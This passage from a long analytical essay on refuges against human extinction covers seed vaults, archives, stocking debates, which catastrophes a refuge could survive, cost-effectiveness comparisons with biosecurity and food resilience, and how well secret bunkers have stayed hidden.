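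Engineers also found that the entrance tube was cracked and carrying more weight than was safe. A new tunnel was expected to cost 155.8 million kroner, according to a document from Norway's parliament. The builders moved heat-producing equipment out of the tunnel and added insulating mats and cooling pipes to help keep the ground frozen, according to High North News' *Svalbard Seed Vault Reparations Nearly Complete*. The seeds were never in much danger, but only because people noticed the fault and could afford to fix it.

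The electricity supply is another weakness. The Crop Trust lists local coal among Svalbard's advantages, but the power station in Longyearbyen, the nearest town, switched in 2023 to diesel, which has to come by ship. If deliveries stopped, the backup generators would eventually run out of fuel too. The seeds would then slowly warm to the temperature of the surrounding rock. They should still last for decades, as long as the permafrost holds and water stays out.

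#### Could survivors use it?

Most survivors would need a seaworthy ship or a working aircraft to reach the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which is more than 900 kilometres from Tromsø, on the Norwegian mainland. Once there, they could find it easily, because it is about a mile from Longyearbyen's airport and a reflective artwork makes the entrance visible from far off. They would have to force the doors if the people with keys were dead.

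Once inside, survivors would have to find the right boxes. The catalogue is an online database, so a refuge meant to draw on the vault should keep a printed copy. A typical sample has about 500 seeds, which for wheat weigh roughly 20 grams, less than a slice of bread. Many samples are old or wild varieties that breeders value for particular traits, and they might grow poorly where the survivors lived.

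Most survivors would do better to look for seed at a nearby grain store or seed merchant than at the Svalbard seed vault. Ordinary wheat from a dry silo usually sprouts for at least a few years after harvest. Svalbard would become more useful later, when established farming communities wanted crops that resisted a new disease or suited a different climate.

### From stored seed to a second harvest

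Suppose that 150 people leave a refuge and want to live on wheat. At 220 kilograms each, they need 33 tonnes a year. Without machinery or fertiliser they might harvest one tonne per hectare, less than a third of today's world average. They sow 100 kilograms per hectare and lose a fifth of each harvest to damp, insects and rats. On *A* hectares, the amount left to eat, in tonnes, is

0.8*A* − 0.1*A* = 0.7*A*

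They therefore need about 47 hectares and 4.7 tonnes of seed. They should also have enough food and seed for a second attempt, in case the first harvest fails:

| | First year | Second year, after a good harvest | Second year, after a failed harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 33 tonnes from the refuge | 33 tonnes from the harvest | 33 tonnes from the refuge |
| Seed | 4.7 tonnes from the refuge | 4.7 tonnes from the harvest | 4.7 tonnes from the refuge |

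The total is about 75 tonnes of grain, which would cost less than $20,000 at $250 a tonne. If the seed had aged so much that only half of it sprouted, survivors would need twice as much for each sowing. Residents of a permanently occupied refuge could keep the seed fresh by eating the oldest grain and replacing it every few years while farms outside were still working. They should choose varieties that produce similar offspring, because many modern hybrids do not.

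The work seems possible with hand tools. If one person needs 50 days to prepare a hectare with a hoe, 100 adults could prepare the land in a little over three weeks. They could cut the crop with sickles in about five days if each person cut a tenth of a hectare a day. They would also have to clear the land, keep animals out, and thresh and grind the grain.

Starting from a Svalbard sample would take much longer. If each seed produces *m* seeds, the number of harvests needed to turn a starting amount *s* into a required amount *S* is

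*n* = ln(*S*/*s*) / ln(*m*)

Careful gardeners might get 50 seeds for each one they sow. Even so, they would need four harvests to turn 20 grams of seed into 4.7 tonnes, and only the fifth could feed everyone. With a tenfold return, producing that much seed would take six harvests. Starting with a full box of 400 wheat samples would shorten this to two or three harvests, but it would mean mixing the varieties, which would defeat the purpose of a gene bank.

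### Archives meant to last for centuries

Several projects try to preserve knowledge for a very long time:

| Archive | Medium | Claimed lifetime | Evidence | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic World Archive, including GitHub's code vault | photographic film | 500–1,000 years | accelerated ageing tests | a magnifier for images of text; a scanner and computer for coded data |
| Memory of Mankind | ceramic tablets | up to a million years | ancient fired clay | good eyesight, or a magnifier for the smallest print |
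| Project Silica | glass | 10,000 years or more | heat, water and scratching tests | a special microscope, a computer and decoding software |

The Arctic World Archive opened in 2017 in a disused coal mine near the seed vault. In 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, deposited a copy of its active public projects there. The 21 terabytes of data fill 186 reels of film, mostly as patterns of tiny dots. GitHub added a plain-text guide that explains how to decode them, but a reader would still have to build or find a computer.

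Engineers extrapolate the film's lifetime from accelerated ageing tests, in which they heat the material to speed up the reactions that destroy it. A year at 80 °C is equivalent to 64 years at 20 °C if the reactions double in speed for every 10 °C of warming, but to 729 years if they triple. The tests also don't account for a flooded mine or a collapsed roof.

Memory of Mankind, which has a simpler design, stores printed ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt. The Austrian ceramicist Martin Kunze started it in 2012. Some Mesopotamian clay tablets are about 5,000 years old, so Kunze's could plausibly last several thousand years, but to last a million they would have to survive 200 times as long as the Mesopotamian ones have. The salt slowly flows and should eventually close around the tablets, which would protect them but force any reader to dig. Kunze gives contributors small ceramic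 tokens marked with the archive's location.

Microsoft's Project Silica stores data in glass by using very short laser pulses to make tiny marks inside it. In 2019 Microsoft stored the film *Superman* on a piece 7.5 centimetres square. Researchers baked, boiled and scoured the glass without losing the data. It may well be an excellent way for a rich society to store records, but survivors would need advanced optics and computing to read them.

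Books would be much more useful to the first generation of survivors. Good acid-free paper can last for centuries in a dry room. A thousand books weigh less than a tonne, and anybody who can read the language can use them straight away. Residents of a refuge can also copy out damaged pages, which isn't possible in an unoccupied mine.

### What should a refuge stock?

Hanson thinks that most books and machines would be little use to a hundred survivors, because tools and skills are valuable only alongside other tools and skills. A nuclear engineer's knowledge, for example, may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A tractor needs fuel, spare parts and mechanics, which depend on many other specialists. Hanson compares stocking a refuge with modern goods to sending poor countries medicines, books and computers that don't suit their needs.

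He expects such a small group to hunt and gather at first, take up farming once there are enough people, and return to industry much later. He would put hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge, and they could bring the tools they already use. They could come in rotation from a protected region where they lived simply and kept up their skills.

Jebari would stock much more advanced equipment, including 3D printers and databases of science and culture as well as solar panels and manuals. He argues that these would shorten the dangerous period when humanity is a small, exposed group. In *The Knowledge* (2014), the British astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell similarly argues that a well-chosen manual could let survivors skip centuries of trial and error by explaining things such as germs, soap and crop rotation.

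#### Does the speed of recovery matter?

Hanson thinks humanity could return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years once it was farming and sharing innovations. He says it matters little on a cosmic scale whether recovery takes 1,000 or 100,000 years.

But a slow start could itself cause extinction. If a small settlement has a 1% chance of dying out each decade, it has a 90% chance of surviving a century at that size, but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Hanson's long timetable is based on the growth rate of ancient farmers, whose numbers doubled about every thousand years. At that rate, 150 people would grow to fewer than 180 in 250 years.

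A population settling empty, fertile land can grow much faster. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and 18 Polynesians landed on Pitcairn Island. Most of the men were dead within a decade, largely through violence, but by 1856 the island had 193 people, which means the population had doubled about every 23 years. At that rate, 150 people would become more than 200,000 in 250 years.

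Pitcairn is also some evidence that Hanson is too pessimistic about whether small groups can farm. But the settlers had a warm climate and iron tools, they included Polynesians who knew the local crops, and ships began to visit in 1808. Survivors of a nuclear winter would face much worse conditions.

#### Which knowledge would be useful?

Survivors could use some written knowledge with hardly any industry. Severe diarrhoea kills mainly through dehydration, which people can often treat with a litre of clean water, six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt. Doctors did not widely adopt this kind of treatment until the 1970s, but survivors could learn it from a single line in a book. Knowing that boiled water is safer would be just as valuable. Hanson's doubts are more convincing about 3D printers, which need electronics and suitable raw materials, or solar power systems, whose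 electronics may fail after 10 to 15 years.

Other skills are hard to learn from a page. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian outback although they were eating nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people used as food. They did not prepare it the local way, so it probably still contained an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

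Jebari proposes having refuge residents practise gardening, medicine and mechanics, which would give them some of the skills needed to rebuild. A year of practice underground would not make them competent farmers, though, so a refuge should probably include some people who have farmed with hand tools for years.

Hanson and Jebari also disagree about fuel. Jebari worries that people have already used up the most accessible coal and oil, which could make it very hard to industrialise again. Hanson expects this to matter little because economic growth does not seem to depend much on natural resources, but his evidence comes from societies that could trade for what they lacked. A shortage of coal and oil would hardly affect survivors' first few harvests, since they could burn wood for cooking and simple metalwork.

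#### If other people survive

Hanson's proposal makes most sense if the people in the refuge are the only survivors. Beckstead points out that if others survived, they would probably include many hunters and farmers, and that most catastrophes would not destroy houses, mines or grain stores.

A refuge might still preserve something rarer, the scientific culture behind modern technology. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that technologically advanced societies arose from a particular set of scientific and industrial practices and might otherwise never have appeared. If Mokyr is right, isolated peoples could keep humanity alive without ever rebuilding modern technology, so books and teachers would be more valuable. Beckstead adds that even survivors who knew this scientific culture might not succeed in rebuilding.

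Hanson suggests testing what works by isolating volunteers near a refuge for a long time and seeing whether they can return to a simple, sustainable way of life. Researchers could give some groups manuals and others an experienced farmer, then compare their second harvests. Nobody seems to have tried this, although it would cost far less than building the refuge.

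## Which blind catastrophes could a refuge save humanity from?

A refuge prevents extinction only if a catastrophe kills everyone outside it and then ends before the occupants run out of supplies. Few known catastrophes would do both. Catastrophes that darken the sky would probably leave survivors in many places. The ones that might kill everyone could also make the outdoors deadly for decades.

### How Beckstead sorted the catastrophes

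Beckstead took the catastrophes that earlier writers had listed and sorted them by whether people in a refuge would survive and make a difference.

| Group | Examples | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | runaway nanotechnology, a physics experiment that destroys the Earth | The refuge would be destroyed too |
| Not destructive enough | earthquakes, hurricanes | Humanity would recover without a refuge |
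| Lasting environmental damage | climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Occupants would come out to the same damage |
| Sole-survivor cases | engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | A refuge could be decisive, but other people would probably survive |
| Food crises | nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes | A refuge adds little food, but might keep its own supply safe |
| Social collapse | a very severe war or pandemic | A refuge adds few people, but they would be organised |

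Hanson included earthquakes and hurricanes because he assumed that a curve fitted to past disasters also holds for much larger ones. Beckstead replies that rock breaks before it can store enough strain for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. Chile had an earthquake of about that size in 1960, and it was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

A refuge with enough stored food might save people from a nearby gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation from a dying star. Much of the harm would come from damage to the ozone layer, which models suggest would largely recover within about a decade. Turchin and Green point out in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that the Earth would also shield places on its far side from some of the direct effects. Bursts close enough to cause serious harm are extremely rare.

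Beckstead leaves out combinations of catastrophes because independent disasters seldom coincide. If two disasters each have a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given decade, the chance of both is 1 in 1 million. But some disasters make others more likely. A nuclear war would wreck hospitals and sanitation, for example, and a country losing that war might use biological weapons.

### Could anyone outside survive the loss of sunlight?

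Nuclear wars, huge eruptions and asteroid impacts can all put particles high in the atmosphere, where they block sunlight, cool the ground and ruin harvests.

The bombs would leave many people alive. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government report that estimated an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Soviet citizens within 30 days. The famine that followed could kill far more. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Some researchers doubt that burning cities would send so much soot so high. Even on Xia's figures, more than a billion people would survive.

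Many of them would be in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and has more ocean to moderate the cold. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on how different regions would cope with global catastrophes. They found no place resilient to everything, but judged Australia the best overall for surviving a loss of sunlight. They also cite a finding that frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude. Switzerland and Finland, which have some of the best shelters, are both well north of that latitude.

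A refuge would have to keep out fallout for weeks and feed its occupants for up to a decade, since models of the largest nuclear wars show cooling that lasts about that long. After that, people could farm outside again. So the refuge would need a large food store much more than a sealed air supply.

The world typically carries over more than 800 million tonnes of cereals from one season to the next. At 220 kilograms per person per year, that would feed some 360 million people for ten years if nobody else ate any of it. Beckstead thinks a refuge might help because survivors would not divide the food that way. Fighting, or pressure to share everything equally, could leave nobody with enough to reach the next good harvest. People in a secret, isolated and well-stocked refuge might then be the only survivors. But an armed group that seized and defended a grain store could also survive.

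#### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

An asteroid about ten kilometres across hit the Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out most of the dinosaurs. In a 2023 model, dust from the impact stopped photosynthesis for almost two years and stayed in the air for up to 15. Debris falling back through the atmosphere may also have heated the surface intensely for some hours.

An asteroid impact large enough to threaten human extinction is close to the ideal case for a refuge. Being underground would protect people from the heat, stored food would get them through the darkness, and they could eventually live outside again. But impacts of this size happen only about once every 100 million years, which is a one in a million chance per century. The current chance is probably lower, because astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids this large, and none of those is on course to hit us in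 the next century.

Supervolcanic eruptions, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, are much more common. One statistical estimate is that they happen about once every 17,000 years, which would mean roughly 18 in the 300,000 years our species has existed. If each had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only a 15% chance of surviving them all.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. But chimpanzees and gorillas survived the same eruptions, so our survival was probably not just luck. Jehn and colleagues report that India and sub-Saharan Africa fared reasonably well after the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Beckstead notes that fewer people today can hunt or farm, but that we have better technology and coordination.

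### Cobalt bombs

The physicist Leo Szilard described the cobalt bomb in 1950 and argued that it could end humanity. The bomb would have a casing of ordinary cobalt, which would absorb neutrons from the explosion and become radioactive cobalt-60. Enough of these bombs might in theory make the whole surface of the Earth lethal.

A refuge would have to hold out for a very long time. If the dose rate outside starts at *R*₀, the number of years until it falls to *R* is

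*t* = 5.26 × log₂(*R*₀/*R*)

Suppose the fallout initially gives off one rad per hour everywhere. Someone outdoors would absorb 450 rads, Sagan's average lethal dose, in 19 days. Refuge occupants willing to accept ten rads a year would have to wait 51 years before leaving. After 30 years, the design life of the reactor in Jebari's refuge, they would still face about 170 rads a year outside.

However, people outside would probably survive too. Beckstead cites a 1950 analysis by James Arnold, who thought the radioactive material was unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everyone and was unsure whether the casing would absorb neutrons as intended. Survivors in cleaner areas would not need a refuge that could last half a century.

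### Engineered pandemics

It is hard for a disease to kill everyone. If it infected all eight billion people and killed 99.9% of them, eight million would remain. To get below Hanson's figure of 100 survivors, it would have to leave fewer than one person in 80 million alive.

Known diseases are far less deadly than that. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) cites estimates that smallpox kills about 15% of the people it infects and that SARS killed 11% in the 2003 outbreak. For Ebola, it gives 65% for mostly African cases and 19% for cases in the United States and Europe, which suggests that good care prevents many deaths.

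An attacker could release several pathogens at once, or one that causes no symptoms for a long time. Untreated HIV typically takes about ten years to cause AIDS. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone considered closing borders. It could also get through the quarantine of a refuge that rotates its residents.

How long a refuge must stay closed depends on where the pathogen can survive. A pathogen that infects only people dies out once nobody outside is infectious, which might take months or a few years. One that also infects animals could last much longer, and some bacteria form spores that survive in soil. Britain tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and did not declare the island safe until 1990.

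### How two regions kept COVID-19 out

A refuge against disease can be much larger than a bunker. Baum and Adams studied Western Australia and China during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when both had very few cases for their size.

Western Australia closed its borders even to other Australians. By 18 January 2022 it had recorded about 1,300 COVID-19 cases and nine deaths in a population of 2.7 million. That is 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 7,153 in Victoria and 8,011 in New South Wales.

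China is a more surprising example, because the pandemic began there and it has land borders with 14 countries. It had officially recorded only nine cases per 100,000 people. Outsiders doubted the official statistics, but an American research institute's estimate of 1,358 per 100,000 was still about a seventieth of its estimate for the United States. China relied on mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. When two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents.

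Neither region cut itself off completely. Western Australia kept exporting iron ore, and its economy grew in 2019–2020 while those of the other Australian states shrank. Baum and Adams call a refuge "open" if it keeps some contact with the outside and "closed" if it allows none. An open refuge can support people elsewhere, but every ship or traveller could bring the disease in.

The much more infectious Omicron variant ended both experiments. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, after most residents had been vaccinated. That spring, Shanghai imposed a lockdown so strict that people ran short of food. China gave up its policy in December, and estimates of the deaths over the next two months range from an official count of about 80,000 to nearly two million. Even the higher figure is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, around half the rate the United States had recorded by January 2022.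 Closing the borders seems to have saved many lives, although it could not keep the virus out forever.

Baum and Adams chose these two regions because they had the lowest case rates of the places compared, so their study shows that such refuges can work but not how often they do. According to *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, a modelling study, even well-organised governments should assume a relatively high chance that they will close the border too late or that the controls will later fail.

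A disease deadlier than COVID-19 would give people a stronger reason to keep a region's border closed. It might also stop deliveries of fuel and medicine, which continued throughout COVID-19. But if even one region the size of Western Australia survived, humanity would not need a 150-person bunker to avoid extinction.

### Refuges that nobody planned

Submarines, islands, polar stations and isolated peoples could all keep some people alive, but they have different weaknesses.

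A nuclear submarine can stay isolated from a pandemic for about three months. That would be long enough to outlast a fast-moving disease, but not a year-long pandemic or a decade without harvests. The US Navy lifted its ban on women serving on submarines in 2010, but most crews are still overwhelmingly male.

Islands can last much longer if they grow their own food. Turchin and Green report that New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they imposed effective quarantines. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship carrying the disease and lost about a fifth of its people.

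There are around a million islands, but Turchin and Green think only a few would make good refuges. They want one several thousand kilometres from large settlements, with 100 to 1,000 people, fertile soil, a harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high in case of tsunamis. Birds could still bring disease, and so could ships that had spent months at sea after a catastrophe.

Pitcairn shows how an island can lose its value as a refuge. Its population grew quickly in the 19th century, but *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024) describes a community of about 31 people, around half of them over 60. The island council worked hard to delay the virus's arrival, but a population that small and old could not restart humanity.

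About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica. They are isolated for only part of the year, and they depend on food from elsewhere. COVID-19 reached a Chilean base in December 2020. A year later it infected about two-thirds of the staff at a Belgian station, although they had tested negative several times on the way.

Isolated peoples need no supplies from outside. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and reject contact with outsiders, apparently came through the 2004 tsunami unharmed. Turchin and Green think they might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared. But they would be very vulnerable to any disease that reached them, because they have had little exposure to common infections.

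These groups are useful partly because they are vulnerable to different catastrophes. A famine that starved a submarine's crew might spare a tropical island, and a tsunami that swept over the island would pass above the submarine without harming it.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could threaten all of these groups at once. Wind and dust might carry the bacteria to remote islands, and a submarine's crew would encounter them on coming ashore. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

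WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away. WHO says mirror organisms could cause life-threatening infections in people, animals and plants, and perhaps do irreversible damage to ecosystems. Only a few existing antibiotics would work against them.

It is far from certain that mirror bacteria would spread so widely. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) uses mathematical models of competing populations to examine whether they could establish themselves in nature. Many nutrients have a left- or right-handed form that mirror bacteria might be unable to use. They would then have to live largely on rare mirror-image nutrients or on nutrients with no handedness, while competing with the microbes already there. In one version of the abstract, mirror life "faces" severe limitations, but in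 another it only "might face" them. A model cannot settle whether mirror bacteria would spread, and even a bacterium that was scarce in soil might be deadly to people whose immune systems could not stop it.

In the worst case, occupants of a refuge with good enough filters might be the only survivors, but they might never be able to leave. A reader of Horn's proposal objected that the main danger was to ecosystems and the food supply, which a shelter could not protect. WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to develop and deploy treatments for every affected species. A refuge would then help only if the bacteria later declined, or if its occupants could develop medicines and resistant crops before their food ran out.

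| Catastrophe | Would people outside survive? | How long must a refuge hold? | Could occupants live outside afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | very probably | weeks for fallout, up to ten years for food | yes |
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | uncertain | hours for heat, 2–15 years for food | yes, with many species gone |
| Supervolcano | very probably | several years | yes |
| Cobalt bombs | probably | about 50 years | yes, with some radiation |
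| Engineered pandemic | probably, unless someone targeted isolated groups | months to years | usually |
| Mirror bacteria | unknown | unknown | perhaps only with new medicines and crops |

### Three replies to Beckstead

Jebari would answer that he wants refuges to protect against catastrophes nobody has thought of, which no list of known ones can include. Beckstead concedes that he can't rule out an unforeseen catastrophe that a refuge would save humanity from. But nearly every catastrophe on his list does too much damage, too little or the wrong kind for a refuge to make the difference, and he expects the same of the ones he hasn't listed.

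Mirror bacteria are a partial test of this argument, because they were not on his 2015 list. At worst, they might kill everyone who lacks protection, which supports Jebari. But they might also do lasting environmental damage, which is one of Beckstead's reasons for thinking refuges would fail. They also show the limits of a general-purpose barrier, since an underground refuge with quarantine but ordinary air filters might keep out every human disease and still let in mirror bacteria.

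The second reply is that a refuge could help even if many others survived. According to Turchin and Green, Jebari told a 2017 workshop that refuges would be important for passing on culture and as "consolidation points" where survivors could gather. Beckstead also considers this one of the more promising uses. He thinks more than one person in 10,000 would survive a typical collapse, which would be at least 800,000 people today. A group of 150 would add almost nothing to their numbers, so its main advantage would be that it was already organised.

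To bring survivors together, the occupants would have to tell strangers where the refuge was, which conflicts with secrecy and quarantine. Ordinary towns might be better at gathering survivors. Jehn and colleagues think Tasmania could be "a refuge in a refuge", because it is an island with a temperate climate and plenty of farmland, and it belongs to a country that is itself fairly resilient. It also has more than half a million people.

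The third reply is that mirror bacteria now provide a plausible sole-survivor case. This is the strongest of the three replies, but it favours prevention at least as much as refuges, because nobody would need a refuge from mirror bacteria if nobody made them. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend treating countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies".

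### Is a refuge worth the money?

If Jebari's refuge cost ten times his price for a submarine, it would cost $20 billion. To use purely illustrative probabilities, if the chance of a sole-survivor case were 1 in 10,000 per century and the refuge had a 50% chance of working, it would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, at a cost of $4 billion for each 0.001 percentage point.

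If *C* is the total cost, *q* the chance of a sole-survivor case and *w* the chance that the refuge works, the cost per 0.001 percentage point is

*C* / (100,000 × *q* × *w*)

The answer changes enormously with the inputs:

| Assumption | *C* | *q* | *w* | Cost per 0.001 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $20 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $4 billion |
| Adding a century of running costs at 2% a year | $60 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $12 billion |
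| Refuge less likely to work | $20 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $20 billion |
| Sole-survivor case much rarer | $20 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | $400 billion |
| One pandemic bunker, at Snyder-Beattie's upper estimate | $300 million | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $60 million |
| Women and supplies added to existing submarines | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $200 million |

The last two rows leave out running costs, which could be large for a bunker that has to stay occupied for a century. The hardest number to estimate is *q*, the chance of a pandemic or war that kills everyone outside the refuge, including people on islands and submarines. If those groups would survive nine out of ten catastrophes that kill everyone else outside the refuge, *q* is a tenth as large as it would be if they survived none, and the refuge is ten times as expensive for the same benefit.

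Whether any of these prices is reasonable depends on whose lives count. In the starting example, the refuge has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving 150 people, so it costs about $2.7 trillion per present life saved. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count equally, and the survivors are certain to recover, it costs 80 cents per life.

Biosecurity looks better on either view. A $1 billion programme would match the $20 billion refuge in the starting example if it reduced the same risk by 2.5%. It could include Snyder-Beattie's 30 million masks for less than half the money. Masks would also save lives in the far more likely pandemics that kill millions without threatening the species.

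Food resilience has a similar advantage. A hypothetical $200 million program could plan how to grow seaweed, move crops to warmer regions and convert factories to make food. This example assumes that a severe loss of sunlight has a 1% chance of happening per century, and would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. If the plans reduced that extinction risk by a tenth, they would cost $2 billion per 0.001 percentage point of risk removed, about half as much as the refuge. If they also saved 1% of five billion people who would otherwise starve, they would cost $400 per present life saved.

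These comparisons apply to the first money spent. Once governments had bought the masks and made the food plans, further spending on them would achieve less, and a cheap refuge might become the better purchase. The $20 billion version would be worth buying only if a sole-survivor case were much more likely than the known blind catastrophes seem to make it.

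## How well have secret facilities stayed hidden?

Governments have kept some bunkers out of the newspapers for decades. They have been less able to stop local people from noticing that something was there, and outsiders can rarely tell how much foreign spies knew. The refuges proposed by Jebari and by Baum and colleagues would also need to stay secret.

A government can try to hide that a place exists, what it is for, or what is inside. One of these secrets may come out decades before the others.

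### The Greenbrier

The bunker for Congress stayed out of the press from 1958 to 1992, although many people in the nearby town knew the hotel's new wing hid something. Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* describes an enormous hole, daily truckloads of concrete, guards, and deliveries including steel doors and 110 urinals. A construction worker gave some boys a ride in a new lift. One boy's father, who ran the local airport and had a security clearance, was horrified and offered to lecture the group on secrecy. The hotel was by far the area's biggest employer, so people had a strong reason to keep quiet.

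There were other clues. Builders used the excavated earth to extend the airport, and the Los Angeles Times' *Cold War relic a tourist draw* notes that it could then take the largest jets, although the town had only a few thousand people. The hotel's historian, Robert Conte, noticed a surprising number of bathrooms, mostly for men, according to KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011). The company that made the blast doors had a photograph, which Brookings dates to about 1960, of its workers standing beside one.

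The hotel hid the bunker's purpose better than its existence. Bugas told PBS that the hotel marked its exhibition hall as a fallout shelter, which gave people an innocent explanation for some of the concrete. Most locals thought the bunker was for the president, which staff could truthfully deny. Conte says nobody guessed it was for 1,100 people.

The secret came out after an anonymous tip to Ted Gup. Conte believes the tipster was a federal employee who objected to paying for the bunker after the Cold War. In the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*, a congressional source similarly suggested that people might be talking more freely because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Gup also interviewed the retired first manager of the cover company that maintained the bunker, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

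When Gup asked for a room in the wing above the bunker, the hotel looked into his background because nobody requested that wing. The hotel's president, Ted Kleisner, told him the idea of a nuclear shelter was preposterous. Kleisner later said he had come across as "one of the least believable liars in the world", according to Deseret News' *Hotel Executive Tried to Stop Story but Government Wouldn't Help*.

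Congressional leaders and the president's national security adviser asked The Washington Post not to publish its story about the bunker. The Post published it on 31 May 1992, two days after The Washington Times had run a shorter story. The leaders then admitted that the bunker had depended on secrecy because it could not withstand a direct hit.

### A plane crash and a break-in

Mount Weather lost its secrecy when an airliner hit the mountain on 1 December 1974, about a mile and a half from the bunker, killing all 92 people on board. A former head of FEMA, the US emergency agency, recalls in *In a Place that Doesn't Exist*, a history of the crash, that rescuers thought it strange to find cars parked near the remote summit. Federal agents kept cameramen away for several hours, and an official spokesman declined to say what the site was for, which attracted more attention.

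Mount Weather's underground complex was 16 years old when a plane crash in 1974 drew public attention to it. According to NBC Washington's *Mt. Weather*, only top federal officials had known about it until then. But the secret had probably reached some reporters, because two Washington journalists put a thinly disguised version, "Mount Thunder", in their 1962 novel *Seven Days in May*. The inside is still largely secret more than 50 years after the crash. Public records show that the site has a police department, a dormitory and a sewage plant, but contain little about what happens underground.

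In Britain, a small group of anti-nuclear activists called the Spies for Peace exposed a network of bunkers. The government planned to run the country from 12 regional seats of government after a nuclear attack. In February 1963 the activists found one of these, RSG-6, at Warren Row in Berkshire, a discovery that Radical History Network (2013) calls "semi-accidental". They returned to take photographs, trace maps, and copy or steal documents.

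On 11 April 1963 the activist group Spies for Peace posted a pamphlet about Britain's secret regional seats of government to newspapers, politicians and the security service MI5. The pamphlet identified several of the sites and gave names and telephone numbers, according to Peace News. Within days, hundreds of people on a protest march had gone to one of the sites, RSG-6. The prime minister told Parliament that there was "nothing sinister or mysterious" about the regional seats (Hansard, 1963). By then police had seized only 16 copies of the pamphlet, and the home secretary thought several thousand were in circulation (Hansard, 1963).

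The site may not have been very secret to begin with. *U.K. SECURITY SCARE*, a press report from that week (Papers Past), quoted a leading campaigner as saying the government was "kidding itself" if it thought the site was secret. The police never caught the activists, and one of them, Nicolas Walter, still published his account anonymously (Walter, 1988).

### Iran's enrichment plants

Iran had to hide its nuclear sites from foreign governments that were looking for them. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz, where work had begun about two years earlier. The group mistakenly thought the plant would make reactor fuel. Analysts in Washington later used commercial satellite photographs to argue that it was for enriching uranium. Some of the photographs showed large underground halls before builders had covered them over.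 American intelligence agencies had probably been watching the site before the announcement.

Iran put its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. In September 2009 it told international inspectors that it was building a second plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had known about the site for years. American officials said Iran had disclosed the plant only because it had learned that they knew about it.

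Construction at Fordow probably began around 2006, about three years before the public learned of the site. Foreign intelligence agencies knew much sooner but kept quiet while they gathered evidence. The owner of a secret site may therefore believe it is still hidden long after an enemy has found it.

### Known places with unknown purposes

Russia's complex at Yamantau is too big to hide. American satellites photographed the construction, and a closed town houses its workers. But Russian officials have reportedly given several explanations, including a mine, a food store and a shelter for leaders. More than 40 years after work began, outsiders still don't know which is true.

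In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a huge military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. Satellite images showed deep excavations across roughly 1,500 acres, where major construction seemed to have begun only the previous year. American officials believed it would include a wartime command centre for China's leaders. The images cannot confirm this, because excavations for a bunker look much like those for other deep structures.

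### Secrets that lasted longer

Some governments have kept facilities secret for decades. Britain prepared its Burlington headquarters in the late 1950s. The journalist Duncan Campbell identified the site in his 1982 book *War Plan UK*, but the government did not declassify it until 2004. Burlington was easier to hide than a new bunker because it occupied an old stone quarry, in an area where the armed forces already used other quarries.

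Yugoslavia spent 26 years building a bunker for 350 people under a mountain near Konjic, in what is now Bosnia. Ordinary-looking houses hid the entrance. The public learned about the bunker only in the 1990s, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, about 40 years after work began.

The closest known case to a small hidden refuge is a chamber in the Rock of Gibraltar. Britain prepared it during the Second World War so that six men could wall themselves in and report on enemy ships if Germany captured the territory. The men expected to stay for at least a year. Germany never invaded, so the chamber was never used. Its existence was a local rumour until cavers found it in 1997, about 55 years after it was built.

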